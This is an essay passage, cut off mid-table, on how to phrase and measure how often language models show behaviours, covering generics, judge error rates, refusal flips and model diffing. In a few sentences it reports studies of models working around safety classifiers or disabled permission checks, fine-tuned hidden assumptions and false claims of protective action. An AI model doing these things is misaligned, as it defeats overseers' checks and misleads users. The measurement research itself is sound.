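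The account also covers the speaker, who chooses between the generic and silence according to which would leave the listener's beliefs closer to the actual prevalence. From the equations above, the probability of choosing the generic is

$$\frac{p^{\lambda}}{p^{\lambda} + m^{\lambda}},$$

where a larger $\lambda$ means a stricter preference for the better option. The generic is the better choice whenever the true rate is above what the listener would have expected. This is how Tessler and Goodman explain why "robins lay eggs" sounds better than "robins are female", although both are true of about half of robins. Many kinds of animal have no members that lay eggs, so 50% is more than a listener would expect. But in nearly every species half of the members are female, so the second sentence tells the listener nothing.

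With $\lambda = 1$ and the invented priors, a speaker would choose the medicines generic with probability 0.57 when the true rate is 0.60, and the leak generic with probability 0.79 when the true rate is 0.01. A specialist might therefore be more willing to write that a model leaks private data when it does so in one answer in a hundred than that it recommends a doctor when it does so in most answers.

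That works among specialists because the speaker has judged the listener's prior correctly. But a member of the public might think software either leaks data or doesn't, and so have a prior like the one in the table. This reader would infer a rate of about 87% from a sentence that the specialist wrote to describe a rate of 1%.

The $p$ in the model is the listener's expectation about the next case, which can differ from the record of past cases. Tessler and Goodman discuss the sentence "Mary handles the mail from Antarctica", which sounds true if that is her job, even if no such mail has ever come. Similarly, a company that trained its model to refuse to help with weapons might write that the model refuses, without having counted any refusals. A reader can't tell from the sentence whether the company measured this behaviour or only intended it.

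Tessler and Goodman tested the account on generics and on sentences about habits ("John runs") and causes. Its predictions closely matched people's judgements, and simpler models did worse. The account also predicts lower estimates for dangerous properties, because people expect those to be rare. An earlier study that Cella and colleagues cite found lower estimates for sentences like "ticks carry Lyme disease".

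### "Usually", "often" and "rarely"

One repair is to add a word for frequency, which changes the claim. "Books are paperbacks" sounds false, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "books are usually paperbacks" and "books are often paperbacks" are true. The adverb makes the sentence about how frequent paperbacks are, but it doesn't give a figure.

Reuter and colleagues measured how people read several such words, with 114 participants for plain properties and 104 for dangerous ones. "Usually", "typically" and "most" got similar figures, all lower than those for generics. For each of these words, and for "some", people inferred a higher share than the minimum they would accept, by about 10 percentage points for plain properties. Many participants put the minimum for "most" between 50% and 70%, but in Cimpian and colleagues' study, people who read a "most" sentence inferred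 an average of 78%. So a writer may correctly say that "most" of the medicines model's answers include advice to see a doctor, when 60.5% do, and still leave readers with an estimate that is much too high.

Reuter and colleagues did not test "often" or "rarely". Unlike "most", which has a boundary at one half, these words have no fixed boundary, and their meaning probably depends heavily on what the reader expects. Tessler and Goodman observe something similar for habits: "Mary climbs mountains" may be true if Mary climbs a few times a year, but three runs in a year are too few for "John runs". By the same logic, 2% of answers would count as "often" for a model leaking private data, but not for one mentioning the weather.

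"Rarely" can cover even larger differences in frequency. A failure in one answer out of 100 and a failure in one out of 100,000 are both rare. At a million answers a day, the first happens 10,000 times and the second 10 times.

### Scientists, laypeople and language models as readers

Readers also differ from one another. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Each conclusion appeared in one of three wordings: a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), the past tense, or a hedged version with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated on five-point scales how broadly the conclusion applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to do anything with it. Peters and colleagues also collected 50 sets of ratings from each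 of two 2025 models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

On average, participants rated the generics as applying more broadly than the past-tense versions (by 0.36 of a point) and the hedged versions (by 0.30). Differences between groups were similar in size. Compared with laypeople, psychologists rated the generics 0.32 of a point narrower and biomedical researchers 0.48 narrower, while ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 broader and DeepSeek 0.53 broader. ChatGPT-5 also rated the generics about one point more credible than laypeople did.

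Differences of a third or half of a point are modest, and a rating can't be converted into a percentage of cases. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that a rating may also mix what the sentence claims with whether the reader believes it. But the results are still awkward for careful writers, because switching from a generic to the past tense lowered breadth ratings less among laypeople, who were readier to overgeneralise, than among psychologists and biomedical researchers.

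Peters and colleagues also asked which wording best reports a statistically significant result with a medium-sized effect. Of the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests that" and only 6% chose the plain generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, often on the grounds that it was direct and easy to understand. DeepSeek was closer to the human participants, choosing "this study suggests" in 56% of its answers.

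### Language models as writers

Language models now write many of the descriptions of other language models, including hypotheses about when a behaviour occurs, so their tendency to use generics matters. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. The researchers counted a conclusion as generalised if it was a generic, put a result in the present tense or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of those 100 abstracts did so for each of four models, first with a simple request and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

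| Model | Simple request | With the accuracy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries broader for three of the four models. In the models whose changes Peters and Chin-Yee sorted by type, the most common change was from a quantified claim to a generic. In one case, the original reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

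Some of the changes they counted are much milder. They counted one summary for changing "was associated with" to "is associated with", which would mislead few readers. The models are also old, and the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Still, on full medical articles, the odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were nearly five times higher for the models than for the experts who write summaries for a medical journal's digest.

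Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised summary of an abstract by 76%, but users of many current models can no longer change that setting. An operator who has a model summarise test results would do better to check that the summary includes each figure. If "60.5% of answers advised seeing a doctor" becomes "the model advises people to see a doctor", the sentence is arguably still true, but readers can't recover the figure from it.

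### The case for generics

Generics have advantages. In *Generics Articulate Default Generalizations*, Leslie argues that they express a basic kind of generalisation that develops early in children, while quantified statements are more demanding. Peters and Chin-Yee, despite their findings, accept that generics can make complicated results easier to understand. One unusual answer would refute an exact rule but not a generic, which allows exceptions.

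People also tend to remember quantified claims as generics. Tessler and Goodman cite an experiment in which adults who had learned that "most spiders shed their skin" tended to recall it later as "spiders shed their skin", but not the reverse. Readers of a report on a model may remember its quantified claims the same way. A writer can prepare for this by choosing generics that are still roughly right when readers take them to mean "nearly always".

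We can use log loss to check which generic statements about the medicines model meet that test. Suppose a reader turns each description into a probability that the model's next answer, to any kind of question, will advise seeing a doctor. The 95% and 78% below are the averages from Cimpian and colleagues' experiments, which used statements about animals, and serve here only as an illustration.

| What the reader has | Probability the reader uses | Expected log loss |
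|---|---|---|
| "The model advises seeing a doctor" | 0.95 | 1.21 |
| "In most answers, the model advises seeing a doctor" | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| No information | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| "60.5% of samples include the advice" | 0.605 | 0.67 |

A reader given the generic claim predicts worse than someone who knows nothing and says 50%. A reader told "most" also predicts worse than that, but by a smaller margin. A reader given the exact rate predicts only slightly better than someone who says 50%, because the rate is not far from 50%.

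The result changes if the writer narrows the claim to "When people describe symptoms, the model advises seeing a doctor." The true rate for these questions is 0.95, so a reader who assumes 95% has a loss of 0.20, the lowest any single probability could achieve on them. The sentence then informs the reader as well as the number would, at least if the reader wants to know what to expect and isn't responsible for the 5% of exceptions.

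For questions about combining medicines, the model gives the advice 40% of the time, and neither plain generic statement conveys this well. If the writer says that the model gives the advice, a reader who assumes 95% has a loss of 1.82. If the writer says that it doesn't, a reader who assumes 5% has a loss of 1.23. Assuming 50% would give a loss of 0.69, well below both.

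## What must a frequency claim state to have a definite meaning?

"60.5% of samples include the advice" contains a figure, which a generic does not, but nobody could check it as it stands. A tester would need to know which model to run, with which settings and on which questions, and what counts as advice to see a doctor. A frequency claim has a definite meaning only if someone else could draw more samples from the same source and label them in the same way. For the medicines model, a full claim would look something like this:

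| Part of the claim | Medicines example (invented) |
|---|---|
| Model version | Version 3.1, with the system prompt of the company's app |
| Decoding setting | Temperature 1.0, top_p 1.0 |
| Prompt distribution | A random draw from the questions about medicines that users sent in June |
| Behaviour label | The answer tells the user to see a doctor; advice to ask a pharmacist doesn't count |
| Who assigned the label | A named judge model, with its instructions and error rates |
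| Count | Yes for 605 of 1,000 answers, one answer to each of 1,000 prompts |

A frequency claim must state the count, because "605 of 1,000" and "3 of 5" both come to about 60%, but a model whose true rate is 30% or 85% could easily give 3 of 5. It must also state the number of prompts, since extra answers to the same prompts can't replace new prompts.

### Which system gave the answers

A model's name often doesn't identify the system a tester ran. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but different safeguards, which block more requests about biology and cybersecurity in Fable than in Mythos. A refusal rate for one may be wrong for the other. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, also affects the model's behaviour. On Anthropic's website,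 safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so a developer who uses the model without them will probably see a different rate.

Sometimes part of the output comes from another model. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards stopped it from answering, the older Claude Opus 4.8 could answer instead. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis counted these substitute answers towards Fable's scores. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the substitutes and one that treated every refusal as a failure. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the switch happened in the middle of a task and was recorded only in a separate log. A tester who read only the response would have attributed Opus's behaviour to Fable.

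### Refusals that change from sample to sample

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how much random draws and temperature affect refusals. Larsen put 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), for a total of 70,080 answers. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A request "flips" if its answers don't all get the same label.

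| Model | Requests that flip in all 20 samples | In 5 samples at temperature 0 | In 5 samples at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Between 18% and 28% of requests flipped, depending on the model. Flips were more common at temperature 1.0 than at zero, but the share of answers that fully complied was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some answers at that temperature may have been too incoherent to engage with the request.

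The flip rate also depends on the number of samples, so "18% to 28% of requests flip" is incomplete without "in 20 samples". If a model complies with a request 1% of the time and otherwise refuses, the request has an 18% chance of flipping in 20 samples and a 33% chance in 40.

The flip rate also depends on which labels are used and which model assigns them. When Larsen merged partial compliance with full compliance, the average rate across the four models fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. Merging partial compliance with refusal lowered it to 11.4%. When a different judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests that flipped rose from 27.3% to 32%.

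Larsen then tested how well a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B represents many, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. Larsen treated the most common label among all the samples for a request as the correct verdict. The table shows how often smaller draws from the same samples gave that verdict.

| Samples drawn | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All temperatures pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
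| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |

When the temperatures were pooled, five samples gave the verdict 96.3% of the time and ten gave it 97.8% of the time. To get agreement above 97%, Larsen recommends one sample per request under greedy decoding, three at low temperature, more than three at higher temperatures, and ten when temperatures are pooled.

These percentages are somewhat too high because each sample is compared with a majority that includes it. If a model refuses a request exactly half the time, one answer predicts a new one no better than a coin toss, yet it matches the majority of its own group of five 69% of the time.

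The pooled figures are also hard to interpret, because they mix four output distributions, one for each temperature, and no ordinary user samples from the mixture. A model that refuses a request 10 times out of 20 might refuse about half the time at every temperature, or always at the two lower temperatures and never at the two higher ones. Larsen acknowledges this limitation. The figure for a single temperature is the relevant one for a system that runs at that temperature.

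Reducing 20 samples to one verdict also discards most of the information in them. In one of Larsen's examples, a request for a copyrighted passage got 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 compliant ones. Its verdict is "refuse", the same as for a request that the model refused 20 times out of 20. Taking more samples makes the verdict more stable, but each prompt still gets a single label, as in an exact rule. The same 20 labels could instead be reported as 10 refusals in 20 samples.

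### One average, very different models

An aggregate rate does not show how a behaviour is spread over prompts. Below are three invented models, each with an aggregate rate of 5%, and the share of prompts that would produce the behaviour at least once.

| How the behaviour is spread | In 1 sample per prompt | In 10 | In 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has a rate of 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| A tenth of prompts have a rate of 50%, the rest zero | 5% | 10% | 10% |
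| 5% of prompts always show it, the rest never do | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A tester who draws one sample per prompt would get about 5% for all three models. But a user who keeps retrying the same prompt on the first model will almost certainly see the behaviour eventually. With the third model, retrying never produces it on 95% of prompts. The third model is probably also easier to fix, since an operator who finds the bad prompts can block them.

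Two samples per prompt are enough to tell the models apart, given enough prompts. Both samples show the behaviour for 0.25% of prompts in the first model, 2.5% in the second and 5% in the third. A frequency claim could include this percentage alongside the aggregate rate.

Larsen's data look much more like the second model than the first. Across the four real models, about 6% of answers fully complied. If the rate had been 6% for every request, around 70% of requests would have produced at least one compliant answer in 20 samples. Only 13% of request-model pairs did (454 of 3,504), and in a typical one of those, the model complied about half the time.

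Requests for copyrighted text seem to account for much of this unevenness. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found 112 of this kind, with a compliance rate of 45.9%. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 samples had the same label, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm varied that much. The categories are rough, but a benchmark with fewer copyright requests would surely have given a lower compliance rate for the same model.

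### Writing down the prompt distribution

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports error rates on two sets of prompts. The first contains difficult conversations that OpenAI's existing models had not handled well, and OpenAI warns that error rates on these don't represent average traffic. For the second, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last answer and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. From these new answers, OpenAI estimates that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. Even this set leaves out conversations with images or other media, and conversations from users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

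Outsiders can't draw more prompts from OpenAI's private traffic. They can do so if the tester writes the prompt distribution as a program, which is the purpose of a programming language that Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, introduce. A Lumos program makes random choices, builds a prompt from them, sends it to the model and checks the answer. One of their programs, "Braking in Rain", tests a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. It works as follows:

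1. Choose at random whether the road ahead has a barrier or is empty.
2. Have a driving simulator produce an image of that scene in heavy rain.
3. Ask the model, "Is it necessary for the vehicle to stop here?"
4. Count the answer as correct if it is "yes" with a barrier or "no" without one.
5. Repeat 200 times and compute a 95% confidence interval for the share of correct answers.

The program defines the prompts much more definitely than the phrase "driving scenes in the rain" does. Anyone with the program, the simulator and the other tools it uses can draw new prompts from the same distribution, or change one line and get a different distribution. In a related pair of programs, the road was clear for a right turn and Qwen2-VL-7B had to say whether the turn was possible. It answered correctly 83.2% of the time in clear weather (interval 78% to 88%) and 6.0% of the time in hard rain (interval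 3% to 10%). A claim about its accuracy on right turns therefore means little unless it also states the weather.

A frequency claim should also state the probabilities of the random choices. In the braking test, a model that always answered "yes" would score 50% if half the scenes had a barrier, and 80% if four-fifths did. Lumos takes these probabilities from a separate function, so a reader needs that function as well as the main program.

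The right-turn result also shows why counts are useful. Chaudhary and colleagues report 200 samples for each program, but 83.2% of 200 is 166.4, so either the percentage or the number of samples must be slightly wrong.

The driving tests used greedy decoding, so the randomness came almost entirely from the scenes. A separate test used adversarial prompts to try to make Qwen3-4B reveal an email address. When answers were sampled with the default decoding setting, the interval for the probability of a leak was 1% to 6%. Across everything the model could generate, not only what the default setting tends to produce, the probability was at least 24% on average. Both figures describe the same model, so a claim about leaks must state whether it covers answers sampled with the default setting or everything the model could generate.

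### When the judge makes mistakes

A frequency claim also depends on the accuracy of its labels. A judge's sensitivity is the share of answers with the behaviour that it labels yes. Its specificity is the share of answers without the behaviour that it labels no. If the true rate is $p$, the expected share of yes labels is

$$\text{observed} = p \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity}).$$

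The first term counts the behaviour that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms. Suppose the true rate is 1%, the sensitivity is 0.95 and the specificity is 0.98. The observed rate is then

$$0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.02 = 0.0293.$$

The tester would report 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate, and about two-thirds of the answers flagged by this apparently good judge would be false alarms. The same judge would distort the medicines claim much less, changing 60.5% to 58.3%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that judge errors push low rates up and high rates down. For this judge, the two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of 28.6%.

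If the tester knows the judge's error rates, solving the equation for $p$ removes the bias:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.0293 - 0.02}{0.93} = 0.01.$$

In practice the tester has to estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. Lee and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration answers. Confidence intervals around the uncorrected rate nearly always missed the true rate, while intervals around the corrected rate covered it about 95% of the time.

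For rare behaviours, the correction is very sensitive to the specificity. If the specificity in the example were 0.97 instead of 0.98, false alarms alone would explain an observed rate of 2.9%, and the corrected estimate would be zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The judge made 3 mistakes on 94 dissimilar pairs, so the study set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%. One mistake fewer would have moved that cut-off to 2.1%, and one more would have moved it to 4.3%.

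It may then be better to estimate the rate from the human labels alone. Suppose people can label a fixed number of randomly chosen answers, while the judge can label as many as the tester likes. By Lee and colleagues' formula, when the true rate is 60.5%, using the human labels to correct the judge in the example gives an estimate with just over a sixth of the variance of one based on the human labels alone. At a true rate of 1%, the corrected estimate has more than twice as much variance. For rare behaviours, people could instead check every answer that the judge flags. At the 1% rate, the judge would flag about 293 of 10,000 answers. Checking them would remove all the false alarms, so the judge's only uncorrected errors would be the 5% of true cases it missed.

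Comparisons between models can also mislead if the judge is more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 1%, but the judge's specificity is 0.98 for the first and 0.96 for the second. The observed rates are 2.9% and 4.9%. If the tester corrects both using the judge's error rates on the first model, the corrected rates are 1.0% and 3.1%, so the second model's rate appears to be about three times the first's.

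Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found in real data that a judge's error rates can differ greatly between the models it grades. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. On these questions, a comparison that used one set of error rates for both models ranked the wrong one higher with high confidence. The error rates in a frequency claim should therefore be measured on answers from the model the claim describes.

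Testers often report the percentage of answers on which two judges agree, but this can be misleading when most answers don't show the behaviour. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), two judges labelled the same 400 answers to harmful requests and agreed on 90.25% of them, mainly because both called 325 answers safe. One judge called 62 answers unsafe and the other called 49 unsafe, but only 36 answers were called unsafe by both. The unsafe rate is 15.5% or about 12%, depending on the judge.

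Judge models are sampled too, so they may label the same text differently on different runs. Larsen looked at 154 requests for which Qwen 2.5 7B had produced identical text five times under greedy decoding. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels to 9 of them, so at least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature zero came from the judge. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other requests, it could account for about 51 of the flips. For Llama 3.1 8B the problem was negligible, with mixed labels for only 1 of 643 requests. Larsen ran the judge at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably added to the noise, so a full claim should also give the judge's decoding setting.

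### Do such numbers give false precision?

A sceptic could object that a figure like 60.5% looks exact but won't hold for a new set of prompts or the next version of the model. The decimal place seems unjustified, since a different judge or hard rain could change the figure by much more than a tenth of a percentage point.

The objection is right about the decimal place, so a tester with 1,000 samples should write "about 60%" and give an interval. But a description without a number, such as "The model usually advises seeing a doctor", depends just as much on prompts and versions, and it gives the reader no way to notice when they change.

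A full frequency claim also remains true after the model or its users change, because it describes a particular set of samples, but the prediction that the next set will be similar may fail. Suppose that in July the medicines model's traffic shifts to 70% questions about symptoms, 20% about combining medicines and 10% about general facts. The aggregate rate rises to 75%, although the model is the same. Someone who knows that the old figure came from June's questions can at least suspect that the new mix of questions caused the rise.

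Rates measured on one set of conversations can help predict behaviour in another, and testers can check these predictions against the real rates. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method replays old conversations with a new model, because hand-picked tests may be a poor guide to how often a behaviour occurs in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that forecasts for GPT-5.4 got the direction of change right 92% of the time for categories of behaviour whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past traffic, the simulated rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2. That test leaves out changes in traffic over time, so errors in real forecasts are probably larger.

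False precision matters more for very low rates. OpenAI's estimate of 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns has two significant figures, but a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless turn in 10,000 would add about 10 false violations per 100,000. OpenAI warns that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours, and compares simulated rates for the new model with simulated rates for the old one. The comparison should remove much of the judge's error if the judge is equally accurate on both models.

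An upper bound avoids the false precision of a second digit. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched helper agents with those checks disabled, in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". Such a claim must still state how many completions were monitored and what share of cases the monitor catches. If it caught only half, the true rate could be almost 0.02%.

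## How do conditional-rate statements say when a behaviour occurs?

The medicines model's overall rate of 60.5% is a weighted average of three rates: 95% for questions about symptoms (kind A), 40% for combining medicines (kind B) and 5% for general facts (kind C). Each of these is a conditional rate, which is the probability that a sample shows the behaviour given that some condition holds.

If $P(x)$ is the probability that prompt $x$ arrives, $p(x)$ is its per-prompt rate and $S$ is the set of prompts that meet the condition, then

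$$P(\text{behaviour} \mid S) = \frac{\sum_{x \in S} P(x)\,p(x)}{\sum_{x \in S} P(x)}.$$

The denominator is the share of prompts that meet the condition. The numerator is the share of all samples that both meet it and show the behaviour. For kind B, this gives $0.12/0.30 = 0.40$. The result is the aggregate rate if every prompt meets the condition, and a single prompt's rate if only that prompt does. Conditions can also concern the model version, the system prompt or anything else a tester records about a sample.

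The three conditional rates predict answers much better than the overall rate does, as the earlier log losses showed. With logarithms to base 2, log loss is measured in bits, and assigning 50% to each side of a coin gives a loss of one bit per toss. Using the conditional rates reduces the expected loss from 0.97 to 0.49 bits per sample. Kind B makes up only 30% of the traffic but accounts for 0.29 of those 0.49 bits, because its 40% rate leaves the outcome almost as uncertain as a coin toss.

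### Support, confidence, precision and coverage

Statements of this form are older than language models. In 1993, Agrawal, Imieliński and Swami proposed a way to search shops' sales records for rules such as "90% of purchases that include bread and butter also include milk". The 90% is the rule's confidence, which is the conditional rate. Its support is the share of all purchases that include bread, butter and milk together. For the medicines model, the figures are:

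| Condition | Share of prompts that meet it | Support for "gives the advice" | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind A | 50% | 47.5% | 95% |
| Kind B | 30% | 12% | 40% |
| Kind C | 20% | 1% | 5% |

Confidence is the third column divided by the second. The exact rules for retrieval systems described earlier are rules with a confidence of 100%.

A conditional rate can be high even when the condition makes no difference. For example, a model that refuses 99% of requests that mention chemistry may also refuse 99% of all other requests. A conditional rate is therefore most useful alongside the aggregate rate or the rate when the condition doesn't hold.

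In 2018, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced Anchors, a method that uses two similar measures to explain one prediction by a machine-learning model. Suppose a classifier labels the review "This movie is not bad" as positive. An anchor is a part of the input that is nearly enough to settle the label, here the words "not" and "bad". To test it, the software makes many altered versions of the sentence that keep those two words and replace others, and runs the classifier on each. The precision of the anchor $A$ is the share of these versions that get the original label:

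$$\text{prec}(A) = P_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid A)}\,[\,f(z) = f(x)\,],$$

where $x$ is the original input, $f$ is the classifier, and $D(\cdot \mid A)$ is the distribution of altered inputs that keep the anchor. Coverage is the probability that an altered input contains the anchor when nothing forces the software to keep it. The search looks for an anchor whose precision is above a threshold, such as 95%, and prefers the one with the most coverage.

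The probability in Anchors comes entirely from the altered inputs, because the classifier is deterministic and always gives the same label to the same altered sentence. With a sampled language model, $f(z)$ would itself be a random draw. A precision of 95%, like an aggregate rate, would then not show whether the exceptions were spread over all the altered inputs or confined to a few.

### How two versions of a model differ

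Developers often want to know what changed between two versions of a model, so the condition is which version produced the answer. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two automatic methods for finding such changes. Both start from two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In the first method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and software groups the lists into general hypotheses. The second method feeds the answers to a separate model and uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features, to find the features that are active more often for one model's answers. Both methods produce sentences of the form "Model A does X more than Model B".

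To test a hypothesis, a judge model reads it alongside pairs of answers to 500 new prompts. For each pair, the judge decides whether the behaviour applies more to one model, more to the other, or to neither. Kempf and colleagues then compute two numbers:

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\text{pairs where the behaviour applies}}{\text{all pairs}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs where it points to the right model}}{\text{pairs where it applies}}.$$

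Earlier work had combined frequency and accuracy into a single score, the difference between how often the judge saw the behaviour in each model. This difference equals frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that applies to 10% of pairs and always points to the right model scores 0.10, but so does one that applies to every pair and points to the right model 55% of the time. It makes sense to report the two numbers separately, because the single score doesn't distinguish a rare, distinctive behaviour from a slight general tendency.

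One experiment used a version of Qwen-2.5-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that this version gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%. This frequency amounts to about 17 of the 500 pairs, and the judge picked the fine-tuned model in all of them. With so few pairs, a 95% confidence interval for the accuracy extends down to about 80%. The frequency also depends on the prompts. WildChat covers many topics, and most of its prompts probably give a model little opportunity to recommend a bad investment. The rate could be far higher among people who ask about money, but measuring it would require prompts about money.

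They also compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a stable version and a preview from September 2025. Both methods found that the preview used more tables, which Google had not documented. A simple text search can find tables, so this was easy to check without a judge. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. The judge had found a difference in table use in 11.4% of pairs, reasonably close to the 13.2-point gap. The judge's frequency therefore seems about right for an easily visible behaviour. Harmful advice is harder to recognise, and this check provides little evidence of the judge's accuracy there.

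In a third experiment, both methods missed a known behaviour. Other researchers had fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. The methods instead found that the fine-tuned model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself or broke off. These differences were real side effects of the training. When Kempf and colleagues later looked for the assumption, they found that no answer in their data stated it. Only a small subset of the prompts could have brought it out, and even on those it appeared rarely and inconsistently. A conditional rate for "prompts where the user's gender matters" would have been based on almost no samples. Kempf and colleagues suggest choosing prompts to suit the behaviour of interest, but that requires some idea of what to look for.

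### Proposing a difference on some samples and testing it on others

A search for differences, like a search for exact rules, will turn up some chance results. Suppose a tester has 20 answers from each of two identical models, and a trait appears in half of each model's answers on average. About 4% of the time, the trait will appear in at least six more of the second model's answers than the first's, for example 13 against 7. A language model that compares the two sets on many traits could easily pick out a chance difference like this and describe it convincingly.

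Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, deal with this by keeping the samples that suggest a hypothesis separate from those that test it. Their method works as follows:

1. Sort the prompts into groups with related content, and have the original and the altered model answer each prompt.
2. Split each group's prompts into two parts. All the answers to one prompt stay in the same part, since answers to the same prompt tend to be alike.
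3. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from the first part, and ask for one sentence describing how the models differ.
4. Show another language model that sentence and a single answer from the second part, without revealing which model wrote it. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one model or the other.
5. Keep the sentence if a statistical test finds that the scores separate the two models, with a correction for the number of sentences tested.

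The correction limits false findings to an expected 5% of the sentences kept. Pope and colleagues tried the method on a model that they had secretly instructed to adopt one of 36 personas. For each persona, they looked at the sentences from 35 groups of prompts designed for other personas. On average, 34.6 of the 35 sentences passed the test, and a separate judge found that about 65% of them described the right persona.

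The remaining 35% of sentences usually described a related but vaguer trait, yet they still separated the models well. AUC measures this separation as the probability that a random answer from one model scores higher than a random answer from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sentences that named the persona averaged 0.96 on new prompts from the same group, and sentences that did not averaged 0.90. A description can therefore predict new answers very well and still be wrong about what the developer changed.

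Testing each sentence on other groups of prompts shows whether the statement needs its condition. For the persona instruction, which applied to every prompt, the average AUC fell only from 0.94 within a group to 0.88 across groups. Real changes to models were harder to describe. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, about 108 of 135 sentences passed on one set of prompts, with an average AUC of 0.74 within groups and 0.69 across them. For knowledge editing, which alters particular facts stored in a model, 41 of 135 sentences passed, and the average AUC was 0.63 within groups and 0.57 across them.

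AUC isn't a rate, however. If the scores were only yes or no, an AUC of 0.74 would mean that the behaviour was 48 percentage points more common in one model than in the other. The rates could be 48% and 0%, or 98% and 50%. Anyone deciding whether to release the altered model needs to know which, so the two conditional rates should accompany the AUC.

### The same model in different situations

A tester can also hold the model fixed and vary the prompt. Lee (2026), in *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, did this to find out when models write that they are taking protective action they cannot take. Lee told each model it was the assistant at a facility, such as a water park or a bar, and described an incident. The models had no tools and could only write text, but some wrote promises to call the police. One, given the role of an assistant on an aeroplane, wrote an offer to fan a passenger's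 burnt arm with its hand.

Most incidents came in two versions. In the first, the injured person tells the story and asks for help. In the second, the people involved argue or talk in front of the model. Some extra variants brought the total to 17 conditions, and Lee ran each of eight models 100 times on each condition, for 13,600 sessions. The table shows the share of sessions with a false claim, first for the single speaker and then for the dialogue. The last column averages Lee's figures over the eight models.

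| Incident | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 | Eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
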